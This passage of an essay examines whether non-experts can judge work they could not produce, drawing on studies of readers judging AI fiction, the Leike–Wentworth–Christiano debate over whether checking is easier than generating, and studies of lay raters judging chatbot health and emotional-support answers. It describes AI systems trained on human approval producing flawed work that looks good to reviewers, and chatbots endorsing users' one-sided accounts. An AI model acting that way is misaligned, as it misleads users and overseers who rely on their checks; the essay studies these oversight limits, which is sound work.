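Readers also had to explain each choice in a few sentences. Lay judges often wrote that a passage flowed well, was organized or was easier to follow. Trained readers averaged 126 words against the lay judges' 79, and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, sentence rhythm and whether an image suited the character.

Trained readers and lay judges sometimes noticed the same feature but judged it differently. In one pair, a passage about a character named Kant used internet slang and a chatty, self-mocking voice. A trained reader praised the voice for making Kant recognizable as a millennial who spends too much time online. A lay judge found the conversational style hard to follow and preferred the simpler passage. Another lay judge, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, complained that the sentences were unbearably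 long. Wallace is known for very long sentences, so in Walton's terms they are a standard feature of prose in Wallace's style. The judge treated them as a fault, as if the passage were ordinary prose.

These examples support only limited conclusions. Readers judging quality saw only the two passages, so they had to recognize an author's style on their own. The instructions also asked them to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, so a lay judge who chose the passage that flowed better was doing roughly what the researchers had asked, even if fluency is a surface cue.

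In the style comparisons, general readers did have a passage by the author to compare with, and still chose between human writers and prompted AI almost evenly, while trained readers chose the human passage about 71% of the time. An example alone was apparently not enough, and the general readers had no instructions on what to look for in it, unlike people given the instruction sheet for chick sexing. Yet they chose the fine-tuned model's passage 80% of the time, in agreement with the trained readers, so they may well be able to recognize a style when the difference is large. This is consistent with Hume's view that the test of a palate is a mixture of faint flavours rather than a strong one.

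The experiment itself may have given the trained readers an advantage. They had written imitations for it and studied 20 excerpts by each author they imitated, so they may have gained some of their skill at recognizing those styles only a few hours before judging.

### Good writing, machine writing, or writing of the approved kind

Training may have made such a difference with prompted AI because the trained readers recognized better writing. Their reasons were specific, and readers working separately often picked out the same details. Two of them objected that an imitation of Annie Ernaux spelled things out too plainly, and one complained that it kept explaining a difference in social class when the characters' behaviour already showed it. In another passage, two readers singled out the same awkward comparison to uncooked spaghetti.

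The trained readers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. On the quality of prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for general readers.

Another possibility is that the trained readers recognized the AI passages as machine-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. When the AI was only prompted, trained readers were much less likely to choose passages with higher Pangram scores. Fine-tuning largely removed this penalty, and general readers showed no such penalty. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning worked by removing habits of AI prose,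 such as clichés, that had put trained readers off.

This analysis adds less than it seems to. Pangram scored nearly all the human passages close to 0 and nearly all the prompted AI passages close to 1, so its score showed little more than whether a human or an AI had written the passage. The estimated penalty on style was a factor of 6.3, almost exactly the inverse of the odds ratio of 0.16. Both numbers mostly reflect the trained readers' preference for the human passages. Clichés don't clearly support either explanation, because they are both a sign of machine writing and a fault. Their density accounted for only 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the trained readers' choices.

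The results after fine-tuning are better evidence that the trained readers were not simply judging quality by whether a machine had written the passage. Their choices were split fairly evenly, with 58% going to the AI, yet their agreement with one another rose to a kappa of 0.67. They must often have agreed that the AI passage was better in some pairs and the human passage in others.

A convention could still have guided the trained readers. They came from a small number of American programmes, and several said in interviews that such programmes push students towards a particular kind of writing. One told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that MFA programmes have a homogenizing impulse no different from that of AI. "Show, don't tell" was a slogan of these programmes in the 1940s and 1950s, and the complaint about the Ernaux imitation closely resembles it. Ernaux often states such things outright, so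 the readers may have marked the imitation down for a feature of her own style.

The trained readers went on to prefer the fine-tuned AI to passages their colleagues had written, so if they were applying a convention, it was not loyalty to their colleagues. But the switch does not rule out a shared taste, because the model had learned from celebrated authors, whose books may have helped form that taste. A few of those authors, such as Jhumpa Lahiri and Sigrid Nunez, hold MFAs themselves. High agreement among the readers does not rule out a shared taste either, since people with the same training can share a bias.

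The interviews offer some support for each explanation. One writer had looked mainly for readability and worried about having chosen easier writing over more unusual writing. Another had expected to be better at spotting AI and was horrified. Both spoke after learning which passages were AI-generated, so their memories of what they had been judging are not very reliable.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could remove only the clichés from prompted passages, or put false labels on some passages to see how much beliefs about their origin matter. They could also recruit trained readers from other countries and literary traditions, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon recommend. On the present evidence, the trained readers were probably responding to real features of the writing that most general readers overlooked or did not mind, but this does not settle whether those features made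 the writing worse.

### Whose taste is the reference judgement

For the prompted passages, each group's accuracy depends on which passage in each pair was better. If the human passage was always better, the trained readers were right about 73% of the time and the general readers about 43%, which is worse than guessing. If the AI passage was always better, the general readers were right 57% of the time and the trained readers only 27%. Fiction has no independent test of quality, like cutting open a chick to check its sex, so nobody can calculate either group's accuracy without first deciding whose judgment counts as correct.

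The case for trained readers is that they notice more, give reasons others can check against the text, and reach similar verdicts. They also have at least some of Hume's marks of a good judge, particularly practice and comparison. But most fiction exists for general readers, which is a reason to give weight to their judgment. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI. If a story's purpose is to please the people who buy it, a critic who says they are wrong to enjoy it has to explain their mistake.

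General readers hardly share a common taste, however. Their kappa was 0.08, so one reader's choice is little help in predicting another's. Some of this disagreement may come from carelessness, although the researchers excluded people who rushed or who used AI to write their explanations. Much of it may be what Hume called blameless difference, as when one reader wants concise prose and another wants rich, ornamented prose. The average of many such readers' ratings can still favor one kind of prose, so training on those ratings could lead an AI system to write in a way that few of them strongly preferred.

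Neither group's preference for the fine-tuned model shows that it writes better than good novelists. The human passages were imitations, written for $75 each by writers who may not have been especially good mimics. The researchers did not compare the AI's passages with the celebrated authors' own work, because readers might have recognized it or found it online. The passages were also too short to test plot or character development.

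In some cases, a work's purpose determines how it should be judged. 銭 argues that genres are sets of rules by which a community regulates how its members appreciate works. If so, someone who applies a genre's conventions may still be judging quality, because meeting those conventions can be part of what someone asked for. A person with no literary training who wants a bedtime story from an AI system can reasonably trust her own reaction and her child's. If she wants a story to submit to a literary magazine, the magazine's editors provide the reference judgement, and her own enjoyment is weak evidence of what they will think.

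## Household goods: whether buyers can judge what they could not make

Hardly anyone who buys a kettle could make one, but someone who uses it every morning soon finds out whether it boils water. Its owner also knows what it is for, whereas people can disagree about the purpose of a short story. If non-experts can judge any work they could not have produced, household goods should be among the easiest cases. Researchers who disagree about whether people can supervise AI systems have argued about these goods at length.

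### Checking a fault that someone else has found

The optimists' main claim is that evaluation is easier than generation. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), defended it in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023). His main example was a large program written by an AI system. People are bad at finding all the bugs in such a program, but if an AI assistant names an input, points to a line and explains what goes wrong there, a programmer can check the claim by trying the input.

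Leike thought the principle held in many other fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can tell which smartphone they prefer without knowing how to build one. Wei adds two examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku puzzle takes far longer to solve than to check, and a website such as Instagram takes a team years to write, but people can quickly see whether it works. Leike also admitted exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than determining whether a given scribble is your signature.

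The sports fan has rules that define winning, and the smartphone buyer is the best authority on her own preferences. The programmer has neither advantage, but she only has to check one specific claim. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato give a precise mathematical form to the common belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements supplied by someone else.

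Confirming the bugs the assistant reports isn't enough to approve the program. The programmer also needs to know that no serious bug remains, and she could confirm every reported bug while missing all the ones the assistant overlooked. Leike acknowledged this. His claim is therefore strongest for an overseer with a good assistant and much weaker for someone looking at the work alone.

### Hiring an expert without being one

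Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator, described an opposite difficulty that he called the design paradox. If the managers of a car company have no taste, they cannot count on getting beautiful cars by hiring a great designer, because they cannot recognize one. Portfolios will not help, because judging them takes the taste the managers lack. Hume's readers have much the same problem when they try to identify a good critic.

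John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that money often fails to buy other kinds of expertise for the same reason. One of his examples is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. The king could afford any physician in Europe, and some country people already believed that milkmaids who had caught cowpox did not get smallpox. But he had no good way to tell this belief from all the worthless remedies, and offering a large reward would mostly have attracted more people selling them.

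Wentworth's readers suggested several ways around the paradox. Someone who can't pick out a good hacker may still be able to tell whether a particular hack works, and a randomized trial can show that a treatment works even when nobody understands why. Checking outcomes like this can remove much of the paradox, but the client has to know what to check. A client who has never maintained a program may not think to ask whether the code will be easy to read and change later. The king's court could not have ordered a randomized trial because it did not know about them.

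### The goods in one house

Wentworth came to think that this question explained most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), he considers things he has bought for his house, including his keyboard, water bottle, flip-flops and refrigerator. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it deeply, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. He did not notice the flaw when he bought the item, so it did not affect his choice, and the manufacturer had no reason to spend money removing it.

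Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks checking a solution is generally easy, and so considers such cases exceptions. Wentworth warns that he is describing Christiano's view in his own terms, and he gives that view almost no chance of being right.

Others in these debates replied that they could tell that a bottle did not leak, a chair was comfortable and a pepper grinder ground pepper, although they could not have made any of them. Wentworth accepts that buyers can check such properties, but he thinks these checks miss much of what matters. He has often adjusted, without noticing, to a chair and screen that kept his neck at an awkward angle, and worked out the problem only once his neck hurt. The pain was a kind of outcome check, but it came late and did not show him which piece of furniture caused it.

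Outcome checks can be even less informative when many people contribute to a product. Wentworth imagines a company in which 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. When the product fails at launch, the worker who made one of the connectors still does not know whether he did his job properly, and finding out would be a large project.

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* objected that calling a product "bad" means little without specifying how much effort may go into finding faults. With enough money, engineers could improve almost anything, but a shopper has little time and only needs the purchase to make her life better. The commenter had also usually found that researching popular products revealed clever features rather than hidden defects. Such experience does not establish how common hidden faults are. Finding out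 would require researching a sample of ordinary objects in depth, which would be possible but expensive.

### The air conditioner with one hose

Two years earlier, for *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (Wentworth, 2022), Wentworth had sorted Amazon's air conditioners by customer rating and looked closely at a portable single-hose model that averaged 4.7 stars out of 5. A single-hose machine takes in air from the room, cools some of it and heats the rest. It blows the cool air back into the room and pushes the hot air out of the window through the hose.

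A portable air conditioner with one hose blows air from the room out of the window. On a hot day, much of the air that replaces it is warm air from outside. The buyer feels a cold breeze at the vent but may not notice the warm air seeping in around doors and windows. A machine with two hoses uses outdoor air to carry the heat away, so it does not draw warm air into the room.

A simple heat balance gives the size of the loss if all the replacement air comes from outdoors:

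net cooling = rated cooling − (air density × heat capacity × airflow × temperature difference)

The airflow is the volume of air that leaves through the hose each second, and the temperature difference is the outdoor temperature minus the room temperature. Suppose a machine has a rated cooling power of 3,000 watts and expels 0.1 cubic metres of air per second. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, and it takes about 1,000 joules to warm a kilogram of air by 1°C. The machine therefore loses about 120 watts of cooling for every degree of difference. If it is 3°C warmer outside than inside, the loss is 360 watts, or 12% of the rated cooling. At a difference of 8°C the loss is 960 watts, or 32%, and at 15°C it is 1,800 watts, or 60%.

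Christiano agreed that the loss was real. He calculated the share of cooling lost as (outdoor − indoor) ÷ (exhaust − indoor), using the temperatures of the outdoor air, the room and the air leaving the hose. The top of the fraction represents the heat each unit of incoming air adds, and the bottom the heat each unit of exhaust removes. For a room cooled from 90°F to 80°F, he expected one-hose machines to be 25–30% less efficient.

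He disagreed more about how badly this misled buyers. In a comment on Wentworth's plan for a test, *Preregistration* (johnswentworth, 2022), he suggested that they might misjudge the machine by only about 10%. He argued that people mostly judge an air conditioner by how cool they and the room feel, and that they would feel much of the loss because the incoming air warms that same room. He added that the official American rating already reduced the capacity of one-hose machines by about 15%, although he thought the reduction was too small.

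Professional reviews might also have warned buyers. *Preregistration* mentions Christiano's evidence from Wirecutter, a product-review site that tested many portable air conditioners and found little difference between the two designs. Wentworth doubted the method because the testers had put their thermometers three and six feet from each machine, where they could easily have missed warm air on the far side of the room.

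### What the thermometers showed

In June 2022 Wentworth fitted a cardboard second hose to his own one-hose air conditioner. He hung thermometers in the corners of the room, along the walls and from the ceiling, and put others outside and in the hose openings. He had said beforehand that he would compare the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature with one hose and with two. He expected the second hose to widen the gap by at least 50%, and most likely to double it. Christiano's estimate implied an increase of 33–43%.

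Both were wrong. The gap grew by 10% with the fan on low and 19% with the fan on high, as Wentworth reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (Wentworth, 2022). But he had also measured the room with the machine off, and it was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors. Cooler rooms next door were probably keeping the temperature down, or the room was slow to warm up. Either way, much of the gap he had planned to measure had nothing to do with the air conditioner. The size of the improvement depends heavily on how one corrects for this:

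| Method, with the fan on high | One hose | Two hoses | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between outdoors and indoors, as planned | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| The same gap, minus the gap with the machine off | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 63% |
| Drop in room temperature compared with the machine off | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |

Wentworth preferred the last method, which ignores changes in the outdoor temperature and agrees with his original guess. Christiano's formula also predicts a large improvement, of 75–180%, when it uses the temperatures Wentworth measured. Christiano had assumed much hotter exhaust, and cooler exhaust carries less heat out of the room per unit of air. The error may therefore have been in his inputs rather than his formula. But Wentworth chose his new method after seeing the results, and warned readers to be suspicious of it for that reason. The outdoor temperature also fell during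 the day, which makes the comparison with the machine off less reliable.

People disagree about whether buyers of one-hose machines are making a mistake. A spare hose costs about $20 and the machine between $300 and $500, so Wentworth thought that informed buyers would obviously pay for a second hose. A commenter who had designed other consumer products replied that a $20 part can have larger consequences, because it may need a bigger box or push the price above what shoppers will pay. Two-hose machines were already on sale, and many people still bought one-hose machines. The commenter also pointed out that the one-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F, which is cool enough for most people. This is weak evidence that the machine works well, because the room was only about 70°F with it off.

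Later reviews suggest that buyers face a trade-off. RTINGS, a site that tests products, found in its *Black+Decker BPACT12HWT Air Conditioner Review* that the single-hose design reduced performance and efficiency but made the machine more compact. A buyer with a small flat might sensibly choose it, but she can see only the size for herself and may learn about the lost cooling only from a tester. The example is good evidence that buyers can use a product without noticing an important property. It is weaker evidence that they would have chosen differently had they known, and it cannot show that most household goods have similar faults.

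### Sending back whatever is hard to check

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues against the optimists with an example from computing. Any programmer can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. Checking is harder here because the checker must handle every possible program, while the programmer can choose to write a type she understands.

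One commenter replied that buyers can reject goods that are hard to check. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile that is only a millionth of an inch over six takes very precise instruments, but the buyer can ask for a taller pile, and a twelve-inch one is easy to make. In the same way, a client can send back any program unless it is obvious that the program will stop running.

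A buyer can also ask for evidence along with the product. For example, it can be very hard to tell from a large number alone that it is the product of exactly two primes. If the supplier provides the two numbers, the buyer can check that they are prime and easily multiply them. A machine-checked proof can similarly help a buyer check some programs.

Mathematicians who say that checking is easier than solving usually have in mind problems in the class NP, where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Most experts believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. Many everyday questions are not of this kind. Wentworth's example is choosing the best fridge for his long-term needs. He could not verify a proof that one fridge was best, because he doesn't understand his own needs well enough to know whether the proof assumes the right ones.

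A buyer who rejects whatever is hard to check also rejects some sound work, which lowers specificity. This hardly matters when a program only has to stop, because simple programs that do so are plentiful. It matters more for the company owner with the indemnification clause. If she rejected every clause whose legal effect she could not confirm, she would reject nearly all of them, including good ones.

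The rule also depends on the buyer knowing when she cannot judge a product. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* observed that an unsure reviewer can ask for an explanation, and that the dangerous errors are the ones the reviewer misses while feeling sure. A buyer who enjoys the cold air from a one-hose air conditioner has no reason to return it. A supplier who wants to deceive her can make this worse by hiding the fault where everything looks simple.

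Optimists answer that another expert or AI system could point out the hidden fault, and that the buyer would then recognize it. They know of few cases where this fails. A sceptic in the same discussion considered the small number of known failures very weak evidence, because people would mostly not notice when it failed.

### Alignment research that nobody can easily check

The dispute matters most to Leike, Christiano and Wentworth because of plans to have AI systems do alignment research. Leike argued that this research must be easier to evaluate than to produce, because otherwise anyone with a good idea would have great trouble convincing colleagues, and the field would have to wait for everybody to think of it independently. The argument is reasonable for ideas that experts can explain to one another. It is less reassuring for research by AI systems trained to win people's approval, and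 Leike himself worried that they might produce proposals that look good but have a fundamental flaw.

He hoped to deal with this in stages. People would first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, then use its help to judge harder tasks, and use those judgements to train a better assistant. Christiano had proposed a related scheme called HCH, in which a person does a little of the work and passes smaller questions to several AI systems. Each of them does the same, until the questions are small enough to answer directly. Repeating delegation many times makes sense if delegation generally works, but Wentworth thinks each handover adds another chance to miss something important. He still thinks there is a significant probability that AI systems will do most alignment work successfully, though he does not expect this approach to work in general.

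Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, make a more detailed form of the objection in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria and answers that experts agree on, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they cannot define exactly what a bus looks like. The researchers are concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

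They expect alignment research to contain many of these. A developer cannot safely release a powerful system just to see whether it does serious harm, so researchers study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or smaller models deliberately made dangerous. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the real system. In physics, later experiments often correct such judgements, as when physicists abandoned the idea that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. With a dangerous AI system, the correction could come too late. Training adds a problem much like the one Wentworth sees in shops. If human approval determines the reward, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

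Splitting the work into parts helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. A reviewer might check separately whether an experiment's code ran correctly, whether the statistics are right and whether the result is relevant to the system the developer wants to release. Relevance is still a matter of judgement, and experts may disagree about it as they did about the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often the parts of alignment research are easier to judge.

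Even correct judgements of the parts can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose each of ten papers has a 10% chance of wrongly finding a dangerous system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance could be about 5%. A reviewer who checked each paper separately could easily miss this. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods of splitting up tasks have no satisfactory way to account for such connections.

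Researchers can test some of these methods without waiting for more advanced systems. Leike suggested planting a subtle flaw in a real answer, then showing people either the original or the altered version, with or without an AI assistant, and counting how often they find the flaw. An audience member warned that an assistant might detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a non-specialist cannot, with the specialist's verdict as the reference. For questions that are hard even for specialists, they suggest using finished research projects whose results came out too late for the AI system to have learned them in training.

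## Health answers and emotional support: what lay raters miss

Replies to people in distress may suit the kind of test Bowkis and colleagues propose. Anyone can read such a reply, and most people have comforted a friend, but counsellors learn to notice things that other readers may miss. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared what counsellors and other readers noticed in the same replies in *What Users Cannot See*.

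### Comforting someone without agreeing with them

Suppose a woman writes that her sister has cancelled dinner again and obviously doesn't care about her. A reply could say that it makes sense to feel hurt (which Chi and colleagues call Soothe), suggest that the sister may be exhausted (Reframe), or agree that the sister doesn't care (Endorse). Soothe means recognizing the person's feelings, calming them down or affirming their worth. Reframe means offering another interpretation, explaining a common psychological pattern or disputing the person's view of who is to blame. Endorse means stating the person's guesses about motives or the future as fact, joining in the blame or intensifying the person's emotions.

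Endorsing a user's account of events can be appropriate, since someone who has been treated unfairly may need to hear that they were. But an AI system gets only one side, and its agreement could reinforce a mistaken account. Similarly, friends who keep going over the same troubles together can become more upset even as they support each other.

The researchers took 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice. The model GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models scored the replies. The friend and therapist replies both soothed more than the default replies, but the friend replies endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies did the opposite. The friend replies were 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist replies to state a guess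 about motives or outcomes as fact, and 7 points more likely to join in the blame.

However, the friend's language was not consistently more heated. A reader who expects harmful agreement to sound angry would miss much of it, because a calm, kind paragraph can include "they clearly don't respect you".

### What 94 readers caught

Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme independently scored 60 of the replies without knowing which persona had produced them. The lay raters were 94 American adults recruited online. Each lay rater read one post and its three replies in random order, and learned only afterwards that an AI system had written the replies. About three lay raters scored each reply.

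The lay raters used a simplified version of the trained raters' rubric, with nine yes-or-no questions about what a reply did and a severity rating for each yes. They also rated how helpful and desirable each reply was, from 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues do not print the simplified wording, and they mention no practice or feedback. The lay raters therefore knew what to look for, but may not have had examples as clear as the drawings on the chick-sexing sheet.

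By majority vote, lay raters caught 60% of the instances of Endorse that both trained raters had marked, with a specificity of 86%. The figures were 67% and 80% for Reframe, and 86% and 59% for Soothe. Lay raters thus recognized Soothe readily but often marked it where the trained raters did not. With Endorse, they were more likely to miss an instance than to mark one wrongly.

The 60% comes from 18 of 30 instances, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%, and endorsement may be no harder to spot than reframing. Each of the three Endorse questions counted separately, so one reply could supply up to three of the 30 instances. The instances were probably fairly clear, though, since both trained raters had found them independently.

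The reference judgement is also weaker here than in chick sexing. The two trained raters agreed well on Soothe (kappa 0.80) but only moderately on Endorse (0.40). Their rubric may partly explain the lower agreement. Raters were to score severity only if a behaviour was present, yet the lowest severity level for stating guesses as fact is labelled "No endorsement". If a reply only repeated the user's view and attributed it to the user, a careful rater might reasonably have marked the behaviour as either present or absent. On Endorse, the average lay score agreed with the average trained score about as well (0.41) as the trained raters agreed with each other, although averaging makes any group look more consistent.

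Individual lay raters hardly agreed about endorsement (their reliability was 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement). A single user is therefore probably worse at detecting endorsement than the majority vote suggests.

The lay raters also found the three personas about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Chi and colleagues conclude that helpfulness ratings have a blind spot. This is plausible, but the friend and therapist differed in endorsement by only about a third of a standard deviation, so even raters who disliked endorsement might have given averages this close. A more direct test would compare the helpfulness ratings of replies that endorsed strongly with those of replies that did not.

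### What a pass is worth

Suppose an overseer reads 100 replies, 20 of which contain endorsement she should block, and she matches the lay majority's 60% sensitivity and 86% specificity. She catches 12 of the flawed replies and misses 8. She also wrongly flags about 11 of the 80 sound ones. Of the 77 replies she passes, 8 are flawed, or about 10%. That is half the original share, which is useful, but her passing a reply is still far from a reliable sign that it is sound.

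The 20% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If *b* is the share of replies that are flawed, *s* the sensitivity and *p* the specificity, then:

share of passed replies that are flawed = *b*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)*p*]

| Flawed replies in 100 | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flawed share of passed replies | Flawed share of flagged replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
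| 5 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 2% | 18% |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 10% | 52% |
| 40 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 24% | 74% |

The overseer cannot easily work out the true rate of flawed replies from her own flags. When 20 replies are flawed, she flags 23, which is close to the true number, but nearly half of those flags are wrong. When the number of flawed replies rises eightfold, from 5 to 40, her flags only double, from 16 to 32.

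Each of the three Endorse behaviours appeared in 19% to 40% of GPT-5.6's replies, so 20% is not an extreme assumption, although many of those instances may have been harmless. The example also treats each reply as a single yes-or-no question, whereas the study's rates come from separate questions about each behaviour.

### Inaccurate medical answers that people believed

Medical questions more often have answers that specialists can call right or wrong. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had the model GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a site where doctors reply. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer and rated 56% of the answers high and 44% low.

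Three groups of 100 people then took part in three experiments. Each person read ten questions with one answer to each. In the experiment that asked for ratings without revealing who had written the answers, the researchers analysed 96 people's responses. Readers called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers valid. Average trust followed the same order, at 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 out of 5. Readers were about as inclined to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice.

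Readers may have given the doctors lower marks because of presentation. Some of the doctors' answers look hastily typed, and one about taping fingers for American football contains several misspellings. The doctors' answers may not have been especially accurate either. The 87% figure is therefore better evidence of a problem than the comparison with doctors is.

The "low accuracy" answers behind that figure included some that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so not all of them were clearly wrong. The labels may also have been too harsh on some AI answers. Physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated those answers well below the doctors' answers, while physicians who did not know found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the four physicians who set the accuracy labels were in the group that knew.

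The readers were mostly aged 18 to 49 and imagined themselves as patients. Someone who actually had the illness might read more carefully, or might be too frightened to. GPT-3 is also very old by 2026 standards. Newer models give fewer inaccurate answers, but the result still suggests that many readers would miss those that remain.

### Five physicians and ten laypeople

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small comparison with newer models. Three chatbots answered 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

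| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Trustworthiness (laypeople) | Actionability (laypeople) | Ease of understanding (laypeople) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.98 | 4.36 | 3.83 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.91 | 3.87 | 4.03 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 3.65 | 4.20 |

The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT's answers and rated them the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople trusted all three models almost equally, but they rated the models differently on whether the advice gave clear steps to take. Their ranking on that question matched the physicians' ranking for accuracy and completeness.

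The two groups judged different qualities, so the comparison is less direct than it looks. The laypeople were in effect asked for an impression, since their instructions defined trustworthiness as whether an answer "sounds" reliable and believable and didn't ask them to look for medical errors.

Lay trust may have varied so little because laypeople were partly judging whether an answer was logically consistent, and the models hardly differed on that. Physicians gave all three models average scores between 4.02 and 4.10 for logical consistency. Laypeople trusted answers more when physicians found them more logical, at least for ChatGPT and Gemini, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.45. This explanation is only a possibility, because Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 such correlations, each from 30 posts, and about two would look significant by chance.

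Both samples are too small to support claims about doctors or patients in general. The laypeople were about 25 on average and nearly all lived in Europe, and most of the physicians were still in specialist training. The researchers also capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its score for completeness.

### Advice that a survivor could follow

Some abusive partners use phones, shared accounts or tracking devices to monitor and control the people they live with. A person who asks a chatbot for help with this has to judge advice about both computer security and a dangerous relationship. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) tested two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two chatbots for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee, on questions drawn from forums and earlier research.

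Two researchers checked the answers against guidance from organizations that support survivors and, where necessary, technical documents about particular products. They found that 86% of 268 answers fell short on accuracy, completeness or safety. Some wrongly recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, as protection against spyware already on the phone. In 49 cases, the researchers thought the answer should have warned that spyware can survive a factory reset if someone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions.

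Another 114 people, all survivors of this kind of abuse, each read five answers and rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers the experts considered flawless and the rest. However, only 22 answers were flawless, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The survivors were also judging whether they could act on the advice, not whether it was correct.

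The experts rated 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, the highest share for any of the four systems, but survivors were most confident about following Aimee's advice and expected the least difficulty in doing so. Survivors gave the lowest confidence ratings to Ruth, whose answers the experts most often found inaccurate, so they did not simply prefer bad advice. Many complained that Ruth's answers were overwhelming, and one of these answers was 692 words long.

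The survivors also raised some of the dangers that the experts had identified. The experts recorded 80 cases in which an answer failed to warn that a change might make the abuser more dangerous. The survivors mentioned this fear 72 times in their comments. One answer suggested getting a separate phone plan, and a participant pointed out that her spouse paid the bills and would want to know why she needed one.

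Survivors and experts sometimes objected to the same technical advice for different reasons. Some survivors said that hidden-device detectors were expensive and complicated, while the experts' main objection was that they are largely ineffective. A survivor who could afford a detector might therefore have bought one and wrongly felt safer. Current systems may give better advice, because neither general model was among the strongest even in 2026 and the researchers did not use extended reasoning. But better advice would not make it easier for a survivor to notice a missing warning about spyware.

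### How easily an answer reads

Lay raters seem to use surface cues such as fluency, which is how easy a text is to read. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, readers said they understood the AI answers better than the doctors', whether or not the AI answers were accurate. Their average ratings for understanding were 4.58 for high-accuracy AI answers, 4.48 for low-accuracy ones and 3.97 for doctors' answers, and their trust ratings followed the same order. The AI answers were not significantly shorter or more positive in tone, and their scores on a standard readability formula were not significantly different. Readers may instead have noticed tidier sentences, fewer typing errors or a more direct reply to the question.

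Because fluent sentences are quick to understand, readers can easily mistake understanding a claim for having checked it. A wrong dose in a well-written sentence doesn't make them stop the way a misspelling does. Omissions, such as the missing cap in the indemnification clause, are even harder to notice. People who evaluate many answers also tend to conflate correctness, relevance and consistency, and to rely more on form as the material becomes denser.

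Rating answers by how easy they are to understand can penalize good ones. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, laypeople found ChatGPT's answers somewhat harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete (correlations of −0.37 and −0.38). A complete medical answer often contains exceptions and conditions, which take effort to read.

A warm manner can similarly make people more willing to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers. In emotional support, warmth is also part of what the person wants. Replies that comfort someone and replies that endorse their views may both be gentle, so a reader can't tell them apart by tone alone. Readers can also be influenced by who they think wrote an answer. Shekar and colleagues found that people trusted accurate AI answers more when the answers were labeled as written by a doctor.

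Telling people what to look for may not be enough to overcome these cues. The lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues were asked directly about each kind of endorsement and still missed two-fifths of the confirmed instances. Someone chatting with an AI system in everyday life has no such questions to prompt her. The study did not test whether worked examples and feedback would have helped the raters.

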